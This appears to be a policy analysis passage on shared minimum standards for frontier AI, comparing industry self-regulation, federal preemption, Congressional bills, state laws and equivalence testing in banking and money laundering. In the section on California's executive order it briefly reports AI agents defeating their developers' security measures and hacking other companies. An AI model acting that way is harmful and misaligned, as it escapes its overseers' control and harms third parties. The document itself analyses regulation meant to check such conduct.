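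V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao compared American states that changed their minimum standards for child care at different times in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011). Stricter standards reduced the number of child care centres, especially in poorer areas, and improved quality in the centres that remained, especially in richer areas. Lowering the limit on infants per worker by one reduced the number of centres by roughly a tenth.

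Hotz and Xiao measured quality partly by whether centres had earned voluntary accreditation, which asks for more than the state minimum. The improvement therefore included practice above the floor, which fits the theory that better firms improve to stay ahead of weaker ones. But families who lost a centre may have turned to informal care that the data didn't cover, so some of the weakest care may have gone unmeasured instead of improving. An AI floor could have a similar effect if users turned to models from developers it didn't cover.

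### The cases side by side

The table separates effects on the weakest members from effects on the strongest wherever the studies allow it. Several report only an average.

| Regime | Outside checks | Sanctions | Measurable outcome | Effect on the bottom | Effect on the top | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None at first; peer review from 1996 | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Toxic releases; accidents | Dirtiest plants may have polluted slightly less | Cleaner plants polluted more than similar non-members; accidents fell on average | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger; Finger and Gamper-Rabindran |
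| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited auditors | Expulsion | Toxic releases; accidents | No detectable average effect | No detectable average effect | Vidovic and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits | Weak | Time out of compliance with air rules | Less time out of compliance on average | The measure can't show it | Potoski and Prakash |
| State planning rules | Varied by state | In Massachusetts, none for failing to carry out a plan | Toxic releases | Lower releases on average, for about six years | Only an average | Bennear |
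| INPO | Inspections by peers | Pressure from peers; shutdown by the regulator | Safety record of plants | Strong pressure on the worst operators | No comparison group | Rees; King and Lenox |
| Nursing home staffing | State inspectors | Citations | Hours of care; patients' health | More staff, mainly aides | Unclear; average skill level fell | Matsudaira; Chen and Grabowski |
| Child care rules | State inspectors | Loss of licence | Number of centres; accreditation | Some centres closed | More centres earned accreditation | Hotz and Xiao |

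The regimes that clearly improved weak performers had either a numerical standard that an inspector could check or a regulator that could close the business. The planning rules are an exception, though their effect seems to have been temporary. Evidence that strong performers declined comes mainly from Responsible Care, which had neither a numerical standard nor such a regulator. This pattern rests on only seven cases, and they differ in how competitive the industry was and in what the floor covered.

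### How AI differs

Very few companies develop frontier AI, and California's law took effect on the same day for all those it covers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every firm in a concentrated industry adopts a programme at once, researchers struggle to identify its effects. They chose to study the chemical industry partly because many companies had not joined its programme. With so few AI developers, a change of leadership at one company could have a larger effect than the law.

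The harms that AI floors are meant to prevent are also much rarer than chemical accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate implies that, without the programme, there would have been a little over four accidents a year for every 100 plants, or about 130 a year across 3,000 plants. With that many accidents, a researcher can detect a reduction within a few years. If each of eight AI developers had a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, there would be one catastrophe about every 12 years on average. A floor that halved the risk would raise that average to 25 years, and nobody could detect the change from the record in time to act on it.

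The nuclear power industry had the same difficulty and dealt with it by counting smaller events that can precede an accident, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. AI developers could count attempts to bypass their safeguards or cases in which a model acts without permission. These counts would be useful only if they rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can trace how a failed pump might lead to a meltdown, but nobody has an equally well-tested account of how a minor AI incident leads to mass harm.

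King and Lenox could also make a long comparison because they tracked the same 246 chemicals for ten years, and the toxicity of those chemicals didn't change. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. A test that was hard for models in 2024 may be trivial now. A developer can therefore keep its safety practice the same while its products become more dangerous.

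However, a requirement to plan could be more useful in AI because the technology changes rapidly. The benefits of the state pollution plans may have faded because plants ran out of cheap repairs. A developer that reviews its framework every year will be looking at new models with new weaknesses, so it may keep finding problems that are cheap to fix.

Finally, the other industries had agreed units of measurement, such as pounds released, hours of care or months out of compliance, but AI safety has none. The nearest equivalent might be the success rate of attempts to get round a model's filters, but that rate depends on who makes the attempts, how long they try and what counts as success, and developers don't yet run a common test.

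## Whether governments may and do go above a shared floor

A higher government can stop the governments below it from going above a shared floor, whereas members of Responsible Care could always pollute less than the programme required. California and Illinois can raise the American AI floor only as long as Congress lets them. In 2026, members of Congress proposed both stopping them and protecting their right to continue.

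### Two kinds of preemption

The federal minimum wage is an example of floor preemption. A covered employer must pay at least $7.25 an hour wherever it operates, and most states require more. Medical device regulation is an example of ceiling preemption. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing a safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this law also blocked a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the federal regulator had approved the device.

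The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings need separate justifications, despite their apparent symmetry. If Congress sets a floor too low, a state legislature, a state agency or a jury can still add protection. Under a ceiling, states cannot correct a federal rule that is too weak or produce evidence that a stricter one works. A ceiling also lets industry concentrate its lobbying on a single federal decision.

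Buzbee's argument is strongest when the main danger is too little regulation. A floor set too high also binds every state, so none can test whether a lighter rule would have been enough.

### States that tie their own hands

Some states have laws that can limit their own power to go above a federal floor. The Clean Water Act lets states protect rivers and wetlands more strictly than the federal government does. In *State Constraints* (2013), the Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation, counted 36 states with laws that could limit the power of state agencies or local governments to protect waters the federal act does not cover. Some of these laws forbid any rule stricter than the federal one, while others require a special justification for stricter rules or protect landowners against rules that reduce the value of their property.

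If a state bans its agency from going further than federal rules, state protection falls whenever federal protection does. Suppose federal rules cover 100 wetlands in such a state. If a court narrows the rules to 60 wetlands, the agency can't protect the other 40 until the legislature changes the law. The Supreme Court removed federal protection from many wetlands in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), which made the restrictions the institute had counted ten years earlier matter more.

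### California's vehicle standards

Federal vehicle emission standards act as a ceiling on state rules rather than a floor, with one exception. The Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California, which regulated car exhaust before the federal government did, can ask the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

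This arrangement has sometimes raised the national standard. California adopted limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2004, more than a dozen states followed, and the federal government later modelled national limits on California's.

But a state that depends on an exception can lose it. California's most recent car standards required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35% of new sales in model year 2026 and all of them by 2035. Eleven other states and the District of Columbia adopted the standards, and the EPA granted a waiver in December 2024. In May 2025 Congress voted to revoke that waiver and two others covering trucks, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. Congress used a procedure that lets a simple majority cancel recent agency rules and stops the agency from issuing similar ones. The Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's audit office had concluded that the procedure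 didn't apply to waivers. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed the resolutions.

When California lost its waiver, the states that had copied its stricter standard lost that standard too, because their right to use it depended on the waiver. Congress could design a similar system for AI, with one state allowed to go further and others free to copy it. Companies would have only two sets of rules to follow, but a later Congress could end the arrangement with one vote.

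### How governments use the freedom to do more

States enforcing a common federal standard decide how often to inspect and punish companies, and many people fear they will be lenient to attract investment. David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) tested this on states' enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws between 1985 and 2000. States responded to the enforcement of states they competed with, whether those competitors were stricter or more lenient. In a race to the bottom, they would have responded only to more lenient ones.

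AI developers have less to gain than factories from locating in a lenient state. A factory answers to the state where it operates, but a developer that sells its model in California, New York and Illinois answers to the attorneys general of all three.

In the European Union, floor preemption between countries is called minimum harmonisation. A directive sets a result that every member country must achieve, and each may go further. The Working Time Directive requires at least four weeks of paid leave a year. Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands require four weeks by statute, while Austria, Denmark, France and Sweden require five.

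Nobody has a simple count of how often EU members exceed directives, partly because a country can go beyond one article and do the minimum on the next. A 2006 British government review led by Neil Davidson looked for cases in which Britain had added unnecessary burdens to European rules, a practice known as gold-plating. It concluded that the problem was probably smaller than critics had alleged. That finding doesn't cover deliberate improvements such as longer holidays, so it doesn't show how often countries choose to do more.

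A fifth week of leave, where the shared minimum is four, benefits a country's own workers, who can vote for it. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to people in other countries, so any one government has less reason to exceed a shared minimum for AI safety.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member country, not a minimum harmonisation law, which would let members set stricter rules. Under its preamble, members may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it. Companies may do more than the act requires, and the EU can raise the requirement for everyone. But a member country such as France or Germany probably couldn't add a compulsory audit, as Illinois did, or lead the others with stricter rules, as California has in the United States.

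### Pressure on the states without a statute

The first attempt to stop US state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

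The order didn't cancel any state law. A state law remains in force until Congress overrides it, an agency does so with powers Congress gave it, or a court strikes it down. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued this at each step. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

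Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after a letter from the administration. The timing doesn't prove that the administration caused either outcome, and Colorado's legislators had already postponed their act before Trump signed the order.

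Other states kept passing AI laws after the executive order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Congress could impose a legal ceiling, and two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have proposed two versions. They released the first, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use.

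The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new national standards. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as raising leading state laws to the national level. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". Both descriptions are fair, because developers would owe similar duties throughout the country and no state could add to its rules on model development until the three years were over.

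The second version, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 23 July. Its preemption clause covers less than the first version's but has no end date. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

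In return, the bill would raise the floor above that of any state. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would do so in four main ways:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose content the states mostly leave to the companies.
- The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
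- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued.

A supporter of strict rules could reasonably accept or refuse that bargain. Suppose the state floor is 20 on an invented scale and would rise by 10 points a year, while the federal law would immediately set both the floor and the ceiling at 40. After one year, the federal floor would be 10 points higher than the states' own floor would have been. After three years, the states would have reached 50, but the federal ceiling would hold them at 40 unless Congress or the federal agency raised it. The bargain therefore looks better to someone who doubts that states would keep raising their standards, or who thinks the early years matter most.

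Courts would have to settle some of the clause's effects. Section 9 doesn't specify whether "new" obligations are those that states adopt after the bill passes or those that go beyond federal law. The sponsors write in their summary that the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws, which suggests that "new" means going beyond federal law. The clause's three areas clearly include Illinois's audit requirement, but they don't obviously include a state rule that requires a particular safeguard or allows officials to shut a model down.

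### What companies have asked for

AI companies want a national standard but disagree about what it should contain. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national rulebook. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

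Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under the bill, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

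The leaked wording is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call the following month for a federal law that is mainly a floor. Amodei may have changed his position after the criticism, or the wording may have gone further than the company intended. The rewritten bill should show more clearly how much freedom Anthropic wants states to have.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaces its ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan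 AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Proposal | Effect on stricter state laws | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act followed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Overrides laws in three areas, with no end date | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Leaves them in force | Summary only |
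| Anthropic's bill | Overrides some of them | Leaked draft; Anthropic has promised to change it |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves them in force | Outline only |

None of these is law, and any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that only light regulation could survive a presidential veto. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets every state add more. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep varying but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

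Floor preemption would also require someone to decide which law is more protective, even when neither is stricter in every respect. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while federal law allows 72 hours but also covers near misses.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single rule often start with cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025, so it shows very little about the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few large developers.

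Conflict between laws is a better argument, though it is easy to exaggerate. If one state requires an incident report within fifteen days and another requires it within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It cannot satisfy both if one state orders it to publish the details of a security flaw at once and another forbids publication until the flaw is fixed. The three frontier laws have differed mainly in ways that let a company comply with all of them by meeting the strictest requirement. As more states pass laws, the chance of a direct contradiction grows, and even compatible laws require separate filings and legal advice.

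National security is probably the strongest argument. The federal government has intelligence about foreign thieves and weapons programmes that state regulators can't see. Its testers have agreements to examine models from five developers before release, according to CSIS, and on 12 June it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. States have no comparable powers. A state that forced a company to reveal how its safeguards work could also endanger people in other states.

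This argument supports giving the federal government the main role. It doesn't by itself support a ban on stricter state rules, because an additional audit in Illinois wouldn't prevent federal officials from conducting their own. Congress could instead forbid states to require the release of sensitive security information, which would address the danger and leave the states' other powers intact.

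State laws also face a democratic objection. A developer that changes its model to satisfy California changes it for people in Texas, who have no vote in California.

### The case for leaving states free

CSIS describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform federal law, and the bills in Congress do borrow from state legislation. Illinois's legislature had already passed its audit bill when the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and both versions of the Obernolte-Trahan bill included outside audits. Trahan's office credited the leading state laws.

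However, Congress would be copying an untried idea, because Illinois's audit duty doesn't apply until 2028. AI is also poorly suited to state trials, which are attractive when a mistake affects only one state and researchers can compare that state with others. A frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so neither condition holds.

The need to revise rules is a better reason to leave states free. States enacted three frontier safety laws in the ten months after September 2025, while Congress enacted none. A three-year federal ban on such state laws, starting the day California's governor signed SB 53, would have lasted until September 2028 and stopped Illinois from requiring audits, however convincing the case for them became. A federal agency with authority to update its rules could reduce this problem, but only if its leaders wanted to update them. The July text of the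 FRONTIER Act would allow the responsible official to raise the size thresholds for coverage, which would exempt some developers.

A federal floor that allows stricter state laws would keep most of the advantages of both systems. But companies would follow the strictest state on each subject, and that state might be wrong. Congress can correct such a mistake by overriding the specific rule once the harm is clear, whereas states could not correct a mistake by Congress under a general ceiling.

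### Whether the AI floor is rising

The American floor has changed several times since September 2025, but some of the most ambitious steps are only proposals.

| Date | Step | What it adds | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Law, in force |
| March 2026 | New York's amended RAISE Act | Faster incident reports than California's | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
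| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | A compulsory compliance audit | Law; audits from January 2028 |
| September 2026 | California's laws on outside reviewers and AI auditors | A way to certify reviewers and register auditors | Law; agencies still have to set it up |
| September 2026 | California's executive order | A study of stricter rules | Binding on state agencies only |
| November 2026 | California's recommendations | Safety standards set by the state | Proposal |

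The enacted laws have mostly added procedures, and neither New York nor Illinois set a minimum level of safeguards. New York's amendment also cut the penalties in the law's first version, so the floor didn't rise in every respect.

Governor Newsom's order of 18 September went further in what it asked officials to consider. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave an agency until 16 November to advise on four changes to state law:

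- stationing independent reviewers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- extending incident reports to more cases in which a developer loses control of a model

The order attributes this change of direction to recent events, including AI agents defeating their developers' security measures and hacking other companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revives parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The shutdown requirement had seemed to have no political support left, but it returned within two years.

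Under the agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, California would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which now write their own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the plan as an alternative to Washington's voluntary approach.

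California's legislature hasn't enacted any of this. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to support it. Congress could also act first. The FRONTIER Act's July text would probably block the compulsory testing, while Trahan's November version would allow it if the testing were more protective than the federal rule.

The record so far suggests that a mild first law does not rule out stricter ones later. The governor who signed SB 53 was proposing much stricter rules within fourteen months. But serious incidents seem to have caused that shift. Nothing in the original law required it, so in a year without such incidents the state could have left developers' duties unchanged. The legislature's 2027 session will be the first real test of whether California can turn a floor that requires procedures into one that requires a level of safety.

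## How a regulator can tell whether local practice meets the floor

When developers choose their own way of meeting a shared floor, a regulator has to judge whether each way is good enough. Suppose the floor requires developers to test, before each release, whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and one company promises a week of testing in its framework. The regulator can check the promise against the rule by reading both. It needs logs or interviews with staff to find out whether the company tested for the full week. If a rival tests for a month, the regulator has to measure both companies' safeguards in the same way to find out whether the week of testing protects the public as well.

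A regulator has to establish whether local rules match the shared standard on paper, whether companies follow them, and whether different practices give the same protection. Regulators in workplace safety, anti-money laundering and banking have each struggled with one of these questions.

### Workplace safety: comparing rules on paper

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets an American state run its own workplace safety programme if its standards and enforcement are "at least as effective" as the federal ones. Twenty-two such programmes cover private employers. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves each programme, pays up to half its cost and monitors it.

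Some local rules are easy to compare with the floor. In 2012 Arizona passed a law requiring most house builders to protect workers from falls only above 15 feet, while the federal rule starts at 6 feet. OSHA rejected Arizona's version in 2015, and the state went back to the federal height.

A whole programme is much harder to compare than a single number. A 2011 report by the Labor Department's inspector general, *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are At Least As Effective*, found that OSHA had been approving state programmes for decades without a way to measure their effect on safety. OSHA relied mainly on counts of activities such as inspections. By that measure, a state that inspected 1,000 offices would look better than one that inspected 500 building sites, although the building-site inspections would probably prevent more deaths. The inspector general recommended that OSHA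 define effectiveness and measure its own results first, to give the states a baseline.

Injury rates alone wouldn't show whether a state meets the floor either. A state with many loggers will have more injuries than one with many accountants, and a state that encourages workers to report injuries will look worse than one that doesn't. California would find it even harder to judge whether a federal AI law was as protective as its own, because SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety to compare the federal law with.

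### Money laundering: grading conduct separately

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives each country two sets of grades. Assessors from other countries first grade its laws against the Task Force's 40 recommendations. They then visit the country, interview officials and banks, and grade how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money.

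The two sets of grades can differ widely. According to the Task Force's 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance*, the share of countries with satisfactory written rules had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. Of the 120 jurisdictions the Task Force had assessed, 52% had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. A regulator that checked only the laws would have passed more than five times as many jurisdictions on this measure as one that checked how the laws were applied.

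Anti-money-laundering assessors grade laws separately from enforcement, so a well-written law cannot make up for weak enforcement. An AI regulator could likewise give developers one grade for having a capability threshold and another for evidence that crossing it changed a decision about release. The second grade would still depend on judgement. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors rely on indirect signs such as prosecutions and confiscations. AI assessors would have a similar difficulty, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work.

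### Banking: measuring whether protection is equal

Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from the major economies, sets the basic minimum at 8% of a bank's "risk-weighted" assets, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The committee's rules have let large banks calculate many of these weights with their own models, so these banks face the same percentage as others but measure part of their own risk.

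In 2013 the committee tested whether the results were comparable. It gave large banks identical hypothetical trading portfolios, and for one diversified portfolio their models produced capital requirements from about €13 million to €34 million. For a study published that July, 32 banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. A bank reporting a capital ratio of 10% might have reported anything from 8% to 12% if it had used a typical bank's estimates, although for 22 of the 32 the change was within one percentage point.

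The July study also estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights for loans came from differences in what they owned. Published figures mix those differences with differences in measurement, and regulators could separate the two only by having every bank assess the same portfolio.

In 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor" to limit the gap. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. In the invented example below, the formula gives €100 billion for each of three banks.

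| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model | €55bn | €70bn | €90bn |
| Lowest total allowed (72.5% of €100bn) | €72.5bn | €72.5bn | €72.5bn |
| Total that counts | €72.5bn | €72.5bn | €90bn |
| Capital at 8%, without the output floor | €4.4bn | €5.6bn | €7.2bn |
| Capital at 8%, with the output floor | €5.8bn | €5.8bn | €7.2bn |

The output floor halves the gap between A and C, from €2.8 billion to €1.4 billion, without anyone having to prove that A's model is wrong. But it is unfair to A if A's loans really are safer than the formula implies, because A must still hold as much capital as B. A could then switch to somewhat riskier loans without needing more capital, a small version of the flattening that critics of shared floors expect. Countries are still phasing the rule in.

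### What a common AI test would need

An AI regulator could replace the standard formula with a standard test that one organisation runs on every developer's model. For example, skilled testers might try to get round the filters that block help with biological weapons. To make the results comparable, they would need the same time, tools and scoring rules for each model, and would have to test the version that customers use, with its safeguards on. They would also have to keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

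Suppose three developers report how often such attempts succeed in their own tests, and the regulator allows a success rate of at most 10%. The table applies the banks' 72.5% rule, though there is no particular reason to use that percentage for AI.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Common test | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| 72.5% of the common result | 14.5% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
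| Rate that counts (the higher of the first and third rows) | 14.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Meets the 10% limit | No | Yes | Yes |

Company A looked safest when each company ran its own tests, but it is the only one that fails the common test. Perhaps A's testers were less skilled or had less time. With a common test, a regulator can find this discrepancy without requiring every developer to use the same filter, so developers can still choose how to meet the floor.

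METR has come closest to such a test. In its first assessment of this kind, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it let each of them withdraw without public notice. Those terms may have persuaded companies to take part, but a regulator would need to compare the companies.

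In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes also published a joint assessment of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded 32.5% of the time on the American institute's cybersecurity tasks, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On a set of the British institute's tasks, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best comparison model on those tasks. A regulator who read only the American result could have concluded that the model was weaker than the best comparison model, while one who read only the British result could have concluded that it was stronger.

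An international network of such institutes has since run exercises in which several countries test the same models, mainly to learn how differences in method affect results. These exercises are useful preparation for a common test, but they don't set a pass mark, and the American states can't order a developer to take part.

### When a state may accept federal rules

The three American frontier laws already provide for one kind of equivalence finding. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a process that is much the same in all three states:

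1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to follow the federal rules files a declaration with the state.
3. The state then treats the developer as meeting the corresponding state duties, provided that it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal requirements, it breaks state law.

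California and New York let developers follow federal rules in place of the state's only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for the safety framework and the independent audit, but sets a stricter condition. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the federal rules to match the state's on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits.

The table applies these conditions to three invented federal rules, assuming that their other details match state law.

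| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within five days | Could accept it, since its own limit is fifteen days | Probably not, since its own limit is 72 hours | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Could accept it | Could accept it | No, because the rule has no audit or risk mitigation |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, equivalent duties on risk, and a yearly audit | Could accept it for incident reports | Could accept it for incident reports | Could accept it for all three duties |

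A developer could therefore use one federal incident rule in California and New York but still have to report separately in Illinois. State officials also have wide discretion. A five-day limit is weaker than a 72-hour one, but an agency might still call a federal rule with the longer limit substantially equivalent if it covered more kinds of incident.

Illinois's conditions concern what the federal text "imposes or states" and what it is "intended" to do. They don't require the state to check whether federal officials enforce the text, so an equivalence finding could repeat OSHA's difficulty. The last step of the process partly makes up for this by letting a state act against a developer that breaks the federal standard even if federal officials don't. But the state has to know about the breach, and under the Illinois text a federal rule can qualify without requiring developers to send their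 incident reports to Illinois.

Morrison Foerster points out that these clauses also serve to make a state law less likely to conflict with federal rules, because companies can comply with the state law by following the federal rules. If Congress passes an AI law without saying whether it overrides state laws, a court may have to decide whether the two can operate together.

### Developers outside the EU Code

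The EU faces the same problem with individual providers, because a provider can meet the AI Act's duties without signing the Code of Practice. If the provider of a model with systemic risk follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider complies.

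Meta is an obvious test case because it refused to sign the Code. If Meta argued that a different safeguard was as good as one in the Code, the AI Office could accept a written comparison, ask for records or evaluate the model itself. An evaluation would give the best evidence that the safeguard was as good, especially if the office ran the same test on models from companies that had signed. A written comparison would take less work, but Meta would choose what to compare.

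### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. Auditors must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety.

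The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises without copying them or taking notes. The auditor's signed report must describe any material departure from the law and explain why it happened. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible have enough authority.

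An audit shows what a company actually does much better than a public document can. If a framework promises 30 days of testing, the auditor can ask for the test records. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether 30 days is enough, so the audit can't show that two companies' safeguards give the same protection. The FRONTIER Act proposes an outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate, which would come closer to showing that.

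Other governments have considered outside audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, and the draft Great American AI Act would have had the federal government license them.

### California's certified verification bodies

Under Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, California will certify outside experts but not require anyone to use them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

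The more ambitious June version of the bill would have had a seven-member commission write two kinds of standard, according to a July hearing analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A minimum compliance standard would have covered what the law already required. An advanced safety standard would have identified systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. Verification organisations would have assessed systems against the advanced standard.

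Neither tier survived. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has no commission and no two-level standard. The table compares the versions.

| | June version | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | A new commission | An existing state agency |
| Minimum compliance standard | Yes | No |
| Advanced safety standard | Yes | No |
| What a verification organisation must be able to assess | Whether a system substantially exceeds the minimum | The risks of a system, and suitable ways to measure them |
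| Must developers hire one? | No | No |

Buehler and Schuett's model suggested that a certificate for passing a higher threshold could reward careful companies for exceeding the floor, which a minimum standard can't do. The June version would have given California such a certificate. Under the law, a developer can still hire a certified organisation and publish a favourable report, but customers have no state standard for comparing it with a rival's.

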